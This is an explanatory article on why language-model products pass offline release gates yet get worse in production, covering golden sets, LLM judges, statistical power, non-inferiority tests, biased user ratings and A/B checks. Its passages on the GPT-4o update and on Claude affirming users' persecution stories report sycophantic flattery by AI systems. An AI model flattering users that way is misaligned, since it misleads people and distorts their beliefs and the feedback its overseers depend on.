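# Why a model can pass offline evaluation and then get worse in production

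## What an offline gate measures and where production can differ

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Companies build products such as support assistants and coding tools on LLMs, and they keep changing those products after launch. An engineer rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), switches to a newer model, or changes how the product looks up documents. Any of these changes can improve some replies and make others worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, and the number of document-based answers that passed the citation and content checks fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30.

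An *offline gate* is a rule that allows or blocks a release based on scores computed before any user sees the new version. It compares the *candidate*, the version the team proposes to release, with the *incumbent*, the version users have now. Gates block many bad versions, but they also let through some that turn out worse for users. They miss these versions because of what they compute.

### A simple release pipeline

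*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from the music service Spotify, works through the example of an assistant that answers customers' support questions. When an engineer writes a new system prompt for the assistant, the team first runs it on the *golden set*, the fixed collection of test inputs, with reference answers or grading criteria, used to compute the gate. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a practitioners' guide from hamel.dev, describes sets that cover core features, past bugs and known edge cases, so the cases aren't meant to be a random sample of what users type.

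The team runs the candidate in a *test build*, a copy of the assistant used for testing, where it answers every item. Ordinary code can grade some replies, for instance by checking that a refund went through. For open-ended replies, teams often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's replies. They give the judge a *rubric*, the written criteria that a person or an LLM judge uses to grade a reply.

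The gate then applies its rule, which can be a single threshold but often has several parts. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that filters false alarms from a scanner for leaked passwords and keys. A new version could advance only if it cut false alarms, kept the share of real credentials it caught within a preset range, and met limits on delay and cost. The chosen version removed 95% of false alarms on the offline data. GitHub treated this as grounds for starting an online experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in production. Schultzberg's gate has three outcomes: release the change, drop it, or send it to an experiment with users.

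After a candidate model passes the gate, the team may run a *replay*, using the model to regenerate replies to stored production conversations before it reaches users. The next stage is a *canary release*, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a typical design in which the candidate receives about ten percent of live traffic, the incumbent serves the rest, and the system rolls back automatically if the candidate's metrics fall.

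An *A/B test* assigns users at random to the incumbent or the candidate and compares outcomes. For the support assistant, the outcome is the share of customers who get a solution without being handed to a human and do not contact support again within seven days. A/B tests are slow. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Meta in which a readout takes seven days and a typical experiment is enough to decide on only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare. Because A/B tests can cover so few candidates, teams rely heavily on offline gates.

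Large companies follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test before a ChatGPT update is released. It calls the offline evaluations a "proxy" for usefulness to users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, did well on most of these checks.

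A gate's accuracy is harder to measure than how often it blocks a build. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 gate runs over four weeks, of which 36 ended in promotion and 2 in a flag for rollback. No promoted build triggered a rollback in later runs, but those runs used the same gate, so this is evidence that the gate's decisions are consistent and doesn't show whether users were better off.

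### From the gate score to production value

Write $v$ for a version, and let all scores run from 0 to 1. The golden set has $n$ items $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with its reference answer or criteria. $T_v$ is the test build of version $v$, and $J$ is the LLM judge's score. The gate score is an average:

$$\hat G(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(x_i,\,T_v(x_i)\big)$$

What the team cares about is a different average. *Production traffic* is the requests real users send to the *served system*, and the served system is everything that produces the reply a user sees: model weights, system prompt, memory, tools, sampling code and hardware. With $D_{now}$ for current traffic, $S_v$ for the served system and $U$ for the benefit to the user, the production value is

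$$P(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{now}}\big[U\big(x,\,S_v(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over requests as they actually arrive. Nobody observes $U$ directly. Even an A/B test records a stand-in, such as whether the customer wrote again.

The two formulas share no ingredient except the version itself, and even that reaches users inside a different system. To compare them, change one ingredient at a time. Let $m(D,B,s)$ be the average score when requests come from $D$, system $B$ replies and $s$ grades. Let $D_{gold}$ be an unlimited supply of fresh items made the way the team made the golden set, $H$ a careful human grade, and $\bar g$ the golden-set score once chance has averaged out. Then

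$$\hat G(v)-P(v)=\delta_{reuse}+\delta_{traffic}+\delta_{system}+\delta_{judge}+\delta_{benefit}+\varepsilon$$

| Term | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_{reuse}$ | $\bar g-m(D_{gold},T,J)$ | golden items to fresh items of the same kind |
| $\delta_{traffic}$ | $m(D_{gold},T,J)-m(D_{now},T,J)$ | fresh items to current traffic |
| $\delta_{system}$ | $m(D_{now},T,J)-m(D_{now},S,J)$ | test build to served system |
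| $\delta_{judge}$ | $m(D_{now},S,J)-m(D_{now},S,H)$ | LLM judge to careful human grading |
| $\delta_{benefit}$ | $m(D_{now},S,H)-m(D_{now},S,U)$ | human grading to user benefit |
| $\varepsilon$ | $\hat G-\bar g$ | sampling error |

A positive term means that the gate score flatters the version.

The reuse term grows when a version does better on the golden items than on similar items. One cause is *contamination*, the exposure of a model to test items or their answers before the test. Another is repeated tuning. A team that adjusts a prompt fifty times against the same 100 items will end up with a prompt that suits those items.

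The traffic term covers two failures, coverage gaps and staleness. A *slice* is a group of requests that share a feature, such as language, task or conversation length. A *coverage gap* is a slice of production traffic that the golden set lacks or barely contains. *Staleness* means that test items lose validity as requests, correct answers or the product change. For example, a correct reply can be marked wrong if the test item is based on last year's refund policy.

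The system tested offline can also differ from the one in production. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) put identical benchmark questions to the same model both in a test with no memory of earlier conversations and in the sessions of logged-in users, and the replies differed markedly. A golden set normally runs without that memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it essential that the tested agent work roughly as the production agent does.

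The judge term is the LLM judge's error relative to careful human graders. The benefit term would remain even if the judge matched those graders perfectly, because people who grade a reply against a rubric are not the customer with the problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 19 practitioners, distinguishes the construct (the quality a team cares about, such as helpfulness) from the metric that scores it and the criterion that sets the pass mark. A gate enforces a criterion on a metric. *Proxy decoupling* is the point at which raising a measured score no longer improves, or starts to worsen, the quality the score stood for.

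*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) separates two sources of sampling error. A model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and a different, equally good set of questions would have produced a different score. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the standard deviation of each count is about 5, so the lead is too small to show that the second model is better. More runs reduce the error from varying answers, but reducing the error from the choice of questions requires more questions.

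The chain is an identity, so its terms always add up, and it explains nothing until someone measures them. Their sizes also depend on the order of the steps. For example, if a judge errs only on Spanish replies, the judge term is zero when measured on an English golden set but large when measured on current traffic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) divides the contributors differently, with optimization pressure as a separate factor, and presents this division as a working hypothesis. It also warns that if the measurement of the target reuses the proxy's items or judge, their shared errors can look like agreement. Many production dashboards have this weakness because live requests arrive without reference answers, as the hamel.dev guide notes, and teams grade them with an LLM judge instead. Such a dashboard removes the traffic and system terms but leaves the judge and benefit terms unchanged.

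### Errors that cancel and errors that favour one version

A gate rarely needs the true value of $P$. It needs to know which of two versions is better. Write 1 for the candidate and 0 for the incumbent, and subtract:

$$\hat G(1)-\hat G(0)=P(1)-P(0)+\sum_k\big[\delta_k(1)-\delta_k(0)\big]+\varepsilon(1)-\varepsilon(0)$$

An error that shifts both versions' scores equally cancels out when the gate compares them, however large it is. But if the candidate is actually worse, an error in its favour that is larger than the real difference will make it look better and reverse the decision.

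The best-known case of a large error that mostly cancelled when models were compared comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They split the change in score much as above, into adaptation to the old test items, a difference between the two sources of images, and chance. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, of which chance could account for about one. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed. PNASNet, the top model on the old images, led AlexNet, a much older model, by 26.4 points on those images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Scores on the old set were therefore a poor forecast of accuracy on the new images, but still showed correctly which of those two models was better.

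Part of the sampling error also cancels, provided both versions answer the same items. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and taking the difference item by item removes the shared effect. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and gives an example in which the variance falls by a third.

Judge error can make a better version fail the gate or a worse one pass, and Schultzberg gives the arithmetic. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones. If these rates hold for both versions, the judge multiplies every true difference by $0.90+0.95-1=0.85$, so a real gain of 2.0 percentage points shows up as 1.7. Now suppose 65% of the candidate's replies are good, but the judge passes only 87% of those good replies, perhaps because of their style. The gate difference becomes $0.85\times2.0-3\times0.65=-0.25$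 points, and a better version fails. If the candidate is instead 2.0 points worse, with 63% good replies, and the judge passes 93% of those good replies, the gate shows a small gain of $-1.70+1.89=+0.19$ points. A larger golden set does not remove this bias, because it only makes the biased estimate more precise.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in live experiments. They had trained a classifier to predict from a reply whether the user would come back within six hours, and they checked its offline verdicts against 113 later A/B comparisons. When the candidate and incumbent used models of the same capability tier, none of the raw score's definite verdicts were in the wrong direction. When the tiers differed, 31 of 32 were. The classifier was the same in both cases, but its error cancelled out between similar models and favoured one side when the models were dissimilar. A corrected score,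 finalised before these experiments ran, gave no wrong-direction verdicts, though its success across tiers depended largely on added information about which side had the higher-tier model. The experiments measured engagement, which is only a stand-in for benefit.

How the candidate differs from the incumbent therefore matters as much as the quality of the golden set. If the golden set lacks long technical conversations, the gap does little harm when the candidate handles them as the incumbent did, but a lot when the new prompt shortens every answer. Contamination favours the candidate when its more recent training data contain a leaked copy of the test. GitHub changed one major variable at a time, which also makes it easier to identify the errors the two versions share.

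A release decision depends on whether, over many past changes of a similar kind, the offline difference predicted the difference in the A/B test. A team can learn that only from a record of changes for which it has both numbers. The usual checks on a gate fall short because they don't establish this. Schultzberg distinguishes three of them, which test whether a judge agrees with people on single replies, whether a benchmark ranks whole models as people do, and whether a score accounts for the effect of a change on individual users.

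### Worse from the first day, or worse later

A version reported to "degrade in production" may have been worse than the incumbent from its first day, so that $P(1)<P(0)$ at release and the gate missed it. Or it may have been as good as the gate indicated and become worse later, because $D_{now}$ or $S$ changed while the gate score did not. Both can happen to the same version.

User prompts change over time, and this shift can hurt a model's performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older data with models trained on data from the same period as the prompts. An LLM judge picked the better reply, and the older-data models lost more often as the gap in months between their training data and the prompts grew. This is a decline relative to models with newer data, and the absolute quality of the replies may have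 fallen by less.

The served system can also change. Commey notes that providers sometimes update a model without giving it a new version number. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) looked for such changes by asking Anthropic's Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, all chosen because the model sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Each change had a standard error of 1.8 points, so the test could have missed a drop of two or three points, but it rules out a much larger one on questions of this kind. Shifting traffic could not have affected the result, because the questions stayed the same.

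A team can find out whether a version was worse from the start by running an A/B test, which compares it with the incumbent over the same days. To detect a later decline, the team compares the version with its own earlier results. Rolling back fixes a bad release, but it may not help with a decline caused by new kinds of request, since the old version would receive those requests too.

When an offline gate works well enough to replace A/B tests, later decline becomes harder to notice. Schultzberg points out that a team that releases on offline scores alone stops collecting user outcomes for the changes the gate approves. The link between score and outcome can then weaken while results from the remaining A/B tests look the same as before. Schultzberg recommends running A/B tests on a random share of the changes the gate would release.

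## Confirming the drop in production and the gate's power to see it

A team usually first learns that a product has gotten worse from falling ratings, complaints or a dip in usage. None of these measures the share of bad replies, and any of them can hold steady or improve while that share rises. An investigation therefore starts by establishing whether quality fell and by how much. The size of the drop determines whether the offline gate had a realistic chance of detecting it.

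### Ratings can improve while replies get worse

Users rate very few replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns (a user message and its reply), or 0.6%.

The few ratings also come from an unrepresentative subset of replies. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes that dissatisfied users rate replies more readily than satisfied users do, so the chance of a rating depends on the quality the team wants to measure. Comparing ratings before and after an update would still show whether quality rose or fell if users' rating habits stayed the same, but an update can change those habits.

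Suppose 10% of replies are bad before an update and 13% are bad after. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of good replies both before and after the update. They give a thumbs-down to 4% of bad replies before the update but only 2% after, because the new version flatters them and its mistakes are more pleasant to read.

| Per million replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 100,000 | 130,000 |
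| Thumbs-up | 9,000 | 8,700 |
| Thumbs-down | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| Thumbs-down as a share of ratings | 30.8% | 23.0% |

Bad replies rose by 30%, but the rating dashboard shows an improvement of almost eight points. If users had kept marking down 4% of bad replies, the thumbs-down share would have risen to 37.4%. If they mark down less than about 3%, the dashboard shows an improvement despite the increase in bad replies.

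Some evidence suggests that users rate flattering replies highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude.ai conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some of them, Claude confirmed persecution stories or grandiose claims in sycophantic language. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, so we can't infer what other users thought, and the study doesn't compare two versions of a model. Still, the result makes the pattern in the example plausible.

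Ratings can still help show which tasks a product handles badly. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) compared the kinds of work people brought to Microsoft's Copilot. Across those kinds of work, thumbs ratings correlated above 0.75 with an LLM's estimate of whether the task was completed. Using ratings to compare two versions of a product is harder, because the versions may differ in how they lead people to click a rating.

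Some teams look for praise or frustration in the user's next message instead. Nam and colleagues found such feedback in about 8% of turns, most of it negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that negative feedback is common in later turns and positive feedback is rare. A version that leads to longer conversations may therefore collect more complaints even if its replies are equally good.

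Public forums are even further from a random sample. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 137,154 posts by 89,346 users and calls them a "highly-imperfect proxy" for all ChatGPT users, partly because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated. Forum posts are useful for learning what to look for, but not for estimating a failure rate.

### Users missing from the logs

Complete logs can mislead too, because the users who had the worst experience may have left. Suppose 1,000 users each send the same number of requests. The 200 with difficult needs get bad replies 30% of the time and the other 800 get them 5% of the time, which makes 10% overall. An update raises these rates to 40% and 6.25%, or 13% overall. If half of the 200 then leave, the logs for the remaining 900 users show 10% bad replies, the same as before the update, although both groups now get worse replies.

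Nam and colleagues found a weak link of this kind, with a correlation of 0.15 between sentiment and returning. Developers who didn't come back in the following four weeks had written more negative messages in the four weeks before. The sample included only people with more than ten requests, so it excluded anyone who tried the assistant twice and gave up. To avoid this bias, a team can set the list of users before the update, follow everyone on it, and report how many stopped using the assistant alongside the quality of the replies the others received.

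Privacy rules also change which conversations a team can study. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes how clicking thumbs up or down at OpenAI or Anthropic can put a whole conversation into the company's training data even when the user has opted out. OpenAI excludes enterprise customers' conversations by default. A team that studies only conversations released under such rules will see too many from users who rate responses and too few from businesses. A filter that deletes conversations with personal details will probably remove more questions about health and money than about programming.

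Heavy users and long conversations account for a disproportionate share of turns. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns and neutral ones about four. If 10% of conversations were negative and the rest neutral, the negative ones would supply 22% of the turns. Rates per turn, per conversation and per user measure different things, so a team that switches between them can create an apparent drop or hide a real one.

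At first, users may test a new version with unusual requests or enjoy it because it is new, and prompts they had tuned to the old version may work badly until they adjust. These effects fade, so the team should plot the difference between versions against the number of days since each user first received the new one. Early test groups may also consist of employees, volunteers or users in a single region. Even with random assignment, a small group can give the wrong impression, as happened with the favourable A/B test before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

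### Grading a random sample

The most direct way to measure the drop is to draw turns uniformly at random from all traffic, either before and after the update or from both arms of an A/B test, and have people grade them. The graders should use one rubric and see the replies in shuffled order, without knowing which version wrote each one. Regrading the old replies at the same time prevents a change in the graders' standards from looking like a change in quality. Tomlinson and colleagues kept a uniform sample of about 100,000 conversations separate from another 100,000 that users had rated, and based most of their analysis on the uniform sample because of possible "strong selection bias" in the ratings.

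A team needs to grade about 1,400 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad replies from 10% to 13%. With 2,000 from each, the 95% interval around the measured difference is about two percentage points either way, so an observed rise of three points would mean a true rise of roughly one to five. The practitioners' guide *AI Evals*, from hamel.dev, advises reading at least 100 traces (full records of a session) to discover how a product fails. That is enough to find kinds of failure but too few to measure a three-point rise, because with 100 graded replies per version the difference has a standard error of 4.5 points.

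A team that wants extra examples from a small slice of traffic might grade 10% of Spanish turns but only 1% of English ones. *Inverse-probability weighting* then restores the true mix by counting each graded turn as one divided by its chance of selection, so an English turn counts 100 times and a Spanish one 10 times. The team can compute these weights because it set the chances itself.

The method can be applied to volunteered ratings only with the probability that a user rates a good reply and the probability that a user rates a bad one, and the logs contain neither. Using rates from before an update makes the problem worse. In the flattery example, dividing 2,600 thumbs-down by the old 4% gives 65,000 bad replies per million when the true number is 130,000. The weighted estimate of the bad share falls from 10% to 7%, although the true share has risen to 13%.

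Weighting by topic doesn't solve this either. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings on 10,232 replies that GPT-4 had already scored, so they knew the true share of good replies was 62.5%. The raw ratings gave 26%, an error of 36 points. Weighting by each topic's response rate still left an error of 25 points, because dissatisfied users responded more often within every topic. The same weighting was almost exact when the simulated response rates varied only between topics.

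For each topic, we know only how many ratings arrived and how many were positive. These two counts aren't enough to determine three unknowns, the quality of the replies and the separate response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan estimated quality to within 8 points by adding rough assumptions about the response rates, but their 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. An interval that wide can't confirm a three-point drop, but grading a few thousand replies can.

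### Checking the A/B test

Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of users, which removes most of these biases as long as the analysis keeps everyone who was assigned. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the MSN website that expanded a rotating display from 12 cards to 16. The corrected analysis found significantly higher engagement with 16 cards. The initial analysis had shown a drop because some users engaged so much with the new version that a bot filter removed them from the data.

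The warning sign was a *sample ratio mismatch*, a split of users that differs from the planned one by more than chance allows. A chi-square test compares the observed number of users $O_j$ in each arm with the planned number $E_j$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_j\frac{(O_j-E_j)^2}{E_j}$$

If an even split was planned, 520 users against 480 gives $\chi^2=1.6$ and a p-value of 0.21, which is unremarkable. A split of 502,000 against 498,000 is closer to even but gives $\chi^2=16$ and a p-value of 0.00006. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* gives a rule of thumb for large tests: a ratio outside 0.99 to 1.01 likely indicates a serious problem. The second split would pass that rule with a ratio of 1.008, so the formal test is safer.

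Microsoft withholds a test's results if this p-value is below 0.0005, and says about 6% of its A/B tests have a sample ratio mismatch. In *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, Fabijan and colleagues (2019) traced the causes at each stage of an experiment. With language models, a likely cause is a filter that depends on the reply. Suppose the candidate writes longer replies and times out more often. If the analysis counts only users who received a complete reply, it drops some of the people the candidate served worst. The filter should use only what happened before the versions could differ, such as whether the user sent a request.

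Measurements can be wrong even when the split is even. In an *A/A test*, both arms get the same version, so any difference comes from chance or a fault in the experiment. A single test is weak evidence, but over many, about 5% should cross a 5% significance threshold. A team can run hundreds with little effort by splitting old logs at random. If 15% cross the threshold, the error bars are too narrow, often because the analysis treats a user's many turns as independent although the experiment assigned whole users. The team also needs some live A/A tests, because splitting old logs won't reveal faults in live assignment or logging.

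To measure slow changes, a team needs a *holdout group*, a random share of users, perhaps 2%, who stay on an old version for months. Comparing them with other users shows what remains after novelty has worn off, and it captures the total of small losses from successive releases that no single A/B test could detect. The team must still count holdout users who leave. The drawbacks are that holdout users go without improvements and that a model provider may retire the old version before the comparison ends.

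### How small a drop the gate can detect

If graded samples confirm a drop of three percentage points, the offline gate may have missed it because the golden set was too small. Anthropic named noisy evaluations as one reason it was slow to confirm a loss of quality in 2025.

On $n$ independent items, a pass rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a version that passes 80% of 100 items this is 4 points, and the difference between two such versions on separate sets of items has a standard error of 5.7 points. *Power* is the probability that a test flags a true drop of a given size. To flag a drop $\delta$ with a chosen power, the gate needs

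$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

items, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on one item. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on how often the team accepts a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ on the power. For 5% false alarms in a one-sided test, which looks only for a drop, and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842. The square of their sum is 6.18.

If each version answers its own set of items and passes about 80%, then $V=0.16+0.16=0.32$. Detecting a drop of 0.03 requires $6.18\times0.32/0.0009$, or about 2,200 items per version.

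Running both versions on the same items makes the comparison *paired*. Items that both versions pass or both fail then add nothing to the difference, and $V$ becomes $d-\delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of items on which the outcomes differ. If the outcomes differ on 10% of items, $V=0.0991$ and about 680 items are enough. On average, 44 of those would go from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

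| Items | Power for a 3-point drop, unpaired | Power for a 3-point drop, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 24% |
| 200 | 19% | 38% |
| 680 | 40% | 80% |
| 2,200 | 80% | over 99% |

hamel.dev's guide says that repeatable test sets often grow to 100 or more examples. With 100 paired items a gate misses a three-point drop about three times in four, so a miss needs no special explanation, although other faults may have contributed. If the gate had 2,200 paired items and still showed no drop, chance is a poor explanation. The team should then look for a systematic difference between the offline test and production.

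Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions. It uses the same formula with a slightly larger variance, 1/9, and a two-sided test, which needs more items because it checks for changes in either direction.

For pass-or-fail items, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. The test counts the items whose result changed between versions and checks whether more of them got worse than chance would explain. If the versions are equally good, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain. With ten changes on a golden set of 100 items, the test flags a drop only if at least nine are losses. In that case, a true three-point drop is flagged only about 9% of the time, so on small sets the exact test misses even more real drops than the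 table suggests.

The test can detect small drops when the evaluation set is large. Kübler and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that stored and processed some of its numbers less precisely, and found a drop of 0.79 points across several benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.00002. They also advise removing items that are unlikely to change, because those items cost money to run and don't help detect a drop. This suits a team that tests the same kind of change repeatedly, because a new system prompt may affect quite different items from a faster way of running the model.

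### What changes the number of items

The number of items needed to detect a drop depends more on the share of items on which two versions differ than on how hard the items are. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy. The two differed on a median of 12% of items, and the middle half of comparisons ranged from 6.4% to 22.5%. Over that range, detecting a three-point drop takes about 430 to 1,540 paired items. A rewritten prompt may change more answers than compression does, so a team should measure the share on its own releases.

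The gain from pairing varies for the same reason. In the example, pairing cut the requirement by a factor of about three. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a median factor of 2.15 among models on a public leaderboard, many of which have less in common than two releases of one product. Even with pairing, 11 of 40 comparisons there involved gaps too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Several standard calculators give the sample size for two independent groups. Kotawala warns that multiplying that output by one minus the correlation between the versions gives half the correct number, or about 340 items instead of 680 in the example.

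Some of the disagreement between versions comes from randomness in the replies. The team can measure how much by running the incumbent against itself, an A/A test for the gate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method by Kaplan that includes this check. Kaplan's method also included comparisons with a known difference, to confirm that the test could detect one. For a release gate, an equivalent would be a prompt the team has deliberately made worse.

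Suppose two runs of the incumbent give different results on 6% of items, and the candidate is equally variable. Then randomness accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 variance in the example, and averaging five answers per item from each version reduces that part to 0.012. The comparison then needs about 350 items instead of 680, but more model calls. Sida Wang found similar gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one, but only 2 to 4 when the paired comparison averaged many answers per problem.

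All these figures assume independent items. Golden sets often contain groups of related items, such as five turns from one conversation or five wordings of one request, and a version that fails one will often fail the others. For groups of size $m$ whose differences have correlation $r$, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$. With five items per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 680 items give about as much precision as 310 independent ones.

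Miller found that the true standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was about three times the naive one. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of another leaderboard. Four gaps were too small to detect reliably when questions were treated as independent, and six were too small when questions were grouped by subject. A team that estimates error by resampling should therefore resample whole conversations or whole requests.

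An LLM judge adds variation that these formulas leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated standard errors that include the effects of changing the judge model or the wording of its prompt. In Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than these corrected ones. Some of this variation may cancel when the same judge grades both versions.

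### "No significant regression" and non-inferiority

Many gates block a candidate only if it is significantly worse than the incumbent. Under this rule, a small golden set makes release easier. If seven of 100 items go from pass to fail and three go from fail to pass, the candidate scores four points lower, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, so the gate lets it through. These data are also compatible with a true drop of about nine points.

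A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The team first states a margin $M$, the largest drop it would accept. The candidate passes only if the data rule out a larger one:

$$\hat D-1.645\,SE>-M$$

Here $\hat D$ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, and $SE$ is the standard error of that difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same procedure with a stricter 95% interval. It advises basing the margin on a practical requirement and setting it before anyone sees the data. For the support assistant, the margin might be the extra share of unresolved problems that the support staff could handle.

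With a three-point margin, the candidate that scored four points lower fails. If the two versions' outcomes differ on 10% of items and the versions are equally good overall, the candidate has an 80% chance of passing with about 690 items. For the same chance, a candidate that is truly one point worse needs about 1,540 items, because it is only two points from the margin, and one that is truly one point better needs about 390.

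However, a gate with a small golden set often blocks harmless changes. With 100 items and a three-point margin, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only 24% of the time. The team then has to enlarge the golden set, accept a wider margin or send undecided candidates to an A/B test. Small losses can also accumulate. Five releases that each lose two points may all pass a three-point test against the previous version, so the team should also compare candidates with a fixed older version. Picking the best-scoring of many variants makes any of these tests too lenient.

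Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Equal average accuracy was weak evidence of equivalence in Singh's data, because in 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the models differed on individual items.

Singh also provides tables of the number of items needed to show that two models are within a margin of each other, at a stated power of 80%. The stated power is accurate for a release gate, which only has to rule out a drop. A full equivalence test also has to rule out a gain, which lowers the power to 60% when the models are equally good. A team that has to rule out both would need about 40% more items to reach 80% power.

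### Failures too rare for the golden set

Some drops consist of a few serious failures, such as revealing another customer's details, that barely move an average. A golden set may contain no such failure at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

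After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a product that sends 100,000 replies a day. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If an update triples the failure rate from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, the updated model still has a 55% chance of passing a 200-item gate without a failure.

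The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Three thousand easy questions reveal little about a failure that occurs when two customers share a name. Teams can write tests for situations where they expect a failure. It should be much more common there, so they need fewer trials to find it. These tests measure the failure rate only in those situations. To calculate a rate for all traffic, teams must also estimate how often the situations occur in production.

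## Checking that the tested system is the one users get

A golden set large enough to detect the confirmed drop will still miss it if the gate tested a different system from the one users have. This cause is worth checking early because the check needs no new test items. The team runs the existing items through both the test build and the served system and compares the scores.

### From the user's request to the reply

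A test build can differ from production at any step in handling a request. The app first assembles the text the model will read, including the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, earlier turns and any stored information about the user. A *chat template* converts this text into a single sequence of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A router then picks a server, the server computes a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code picks a token.

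The same weights can perform differently depending on who runs them. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models so other companies can host them, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes widespread differences between the official service and other hosts. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Moonshot's test suite for hosts therefore checks these settings first. It also includes mathematics problems with long answers, because short benchmarks can miss cache faults and the damage from *quantization*, which means storing weights with fewer bits. Chat templates can also affect results, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article on debugging Kimi K2's tool calls, recommends copies of the model with templates newer than a particular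 revision.

Even an unchanged service doesn't return exactly the same probabilities twice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: other users' requests in the same batch affect the result, and successive requests may go to different chips. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. A team therefore has to compare scores or distributions of replies from the tested and production systems, rather than just check for identical text.

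Some differences are harmless. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. Engineers compared the exact tokens that several months of software versions had sent to the model and found two extra newlines around the tool descriptions. They concluded that these did not affect performance.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude models were giving worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that served the models. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips and aimed for the same quality on all of them.

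| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
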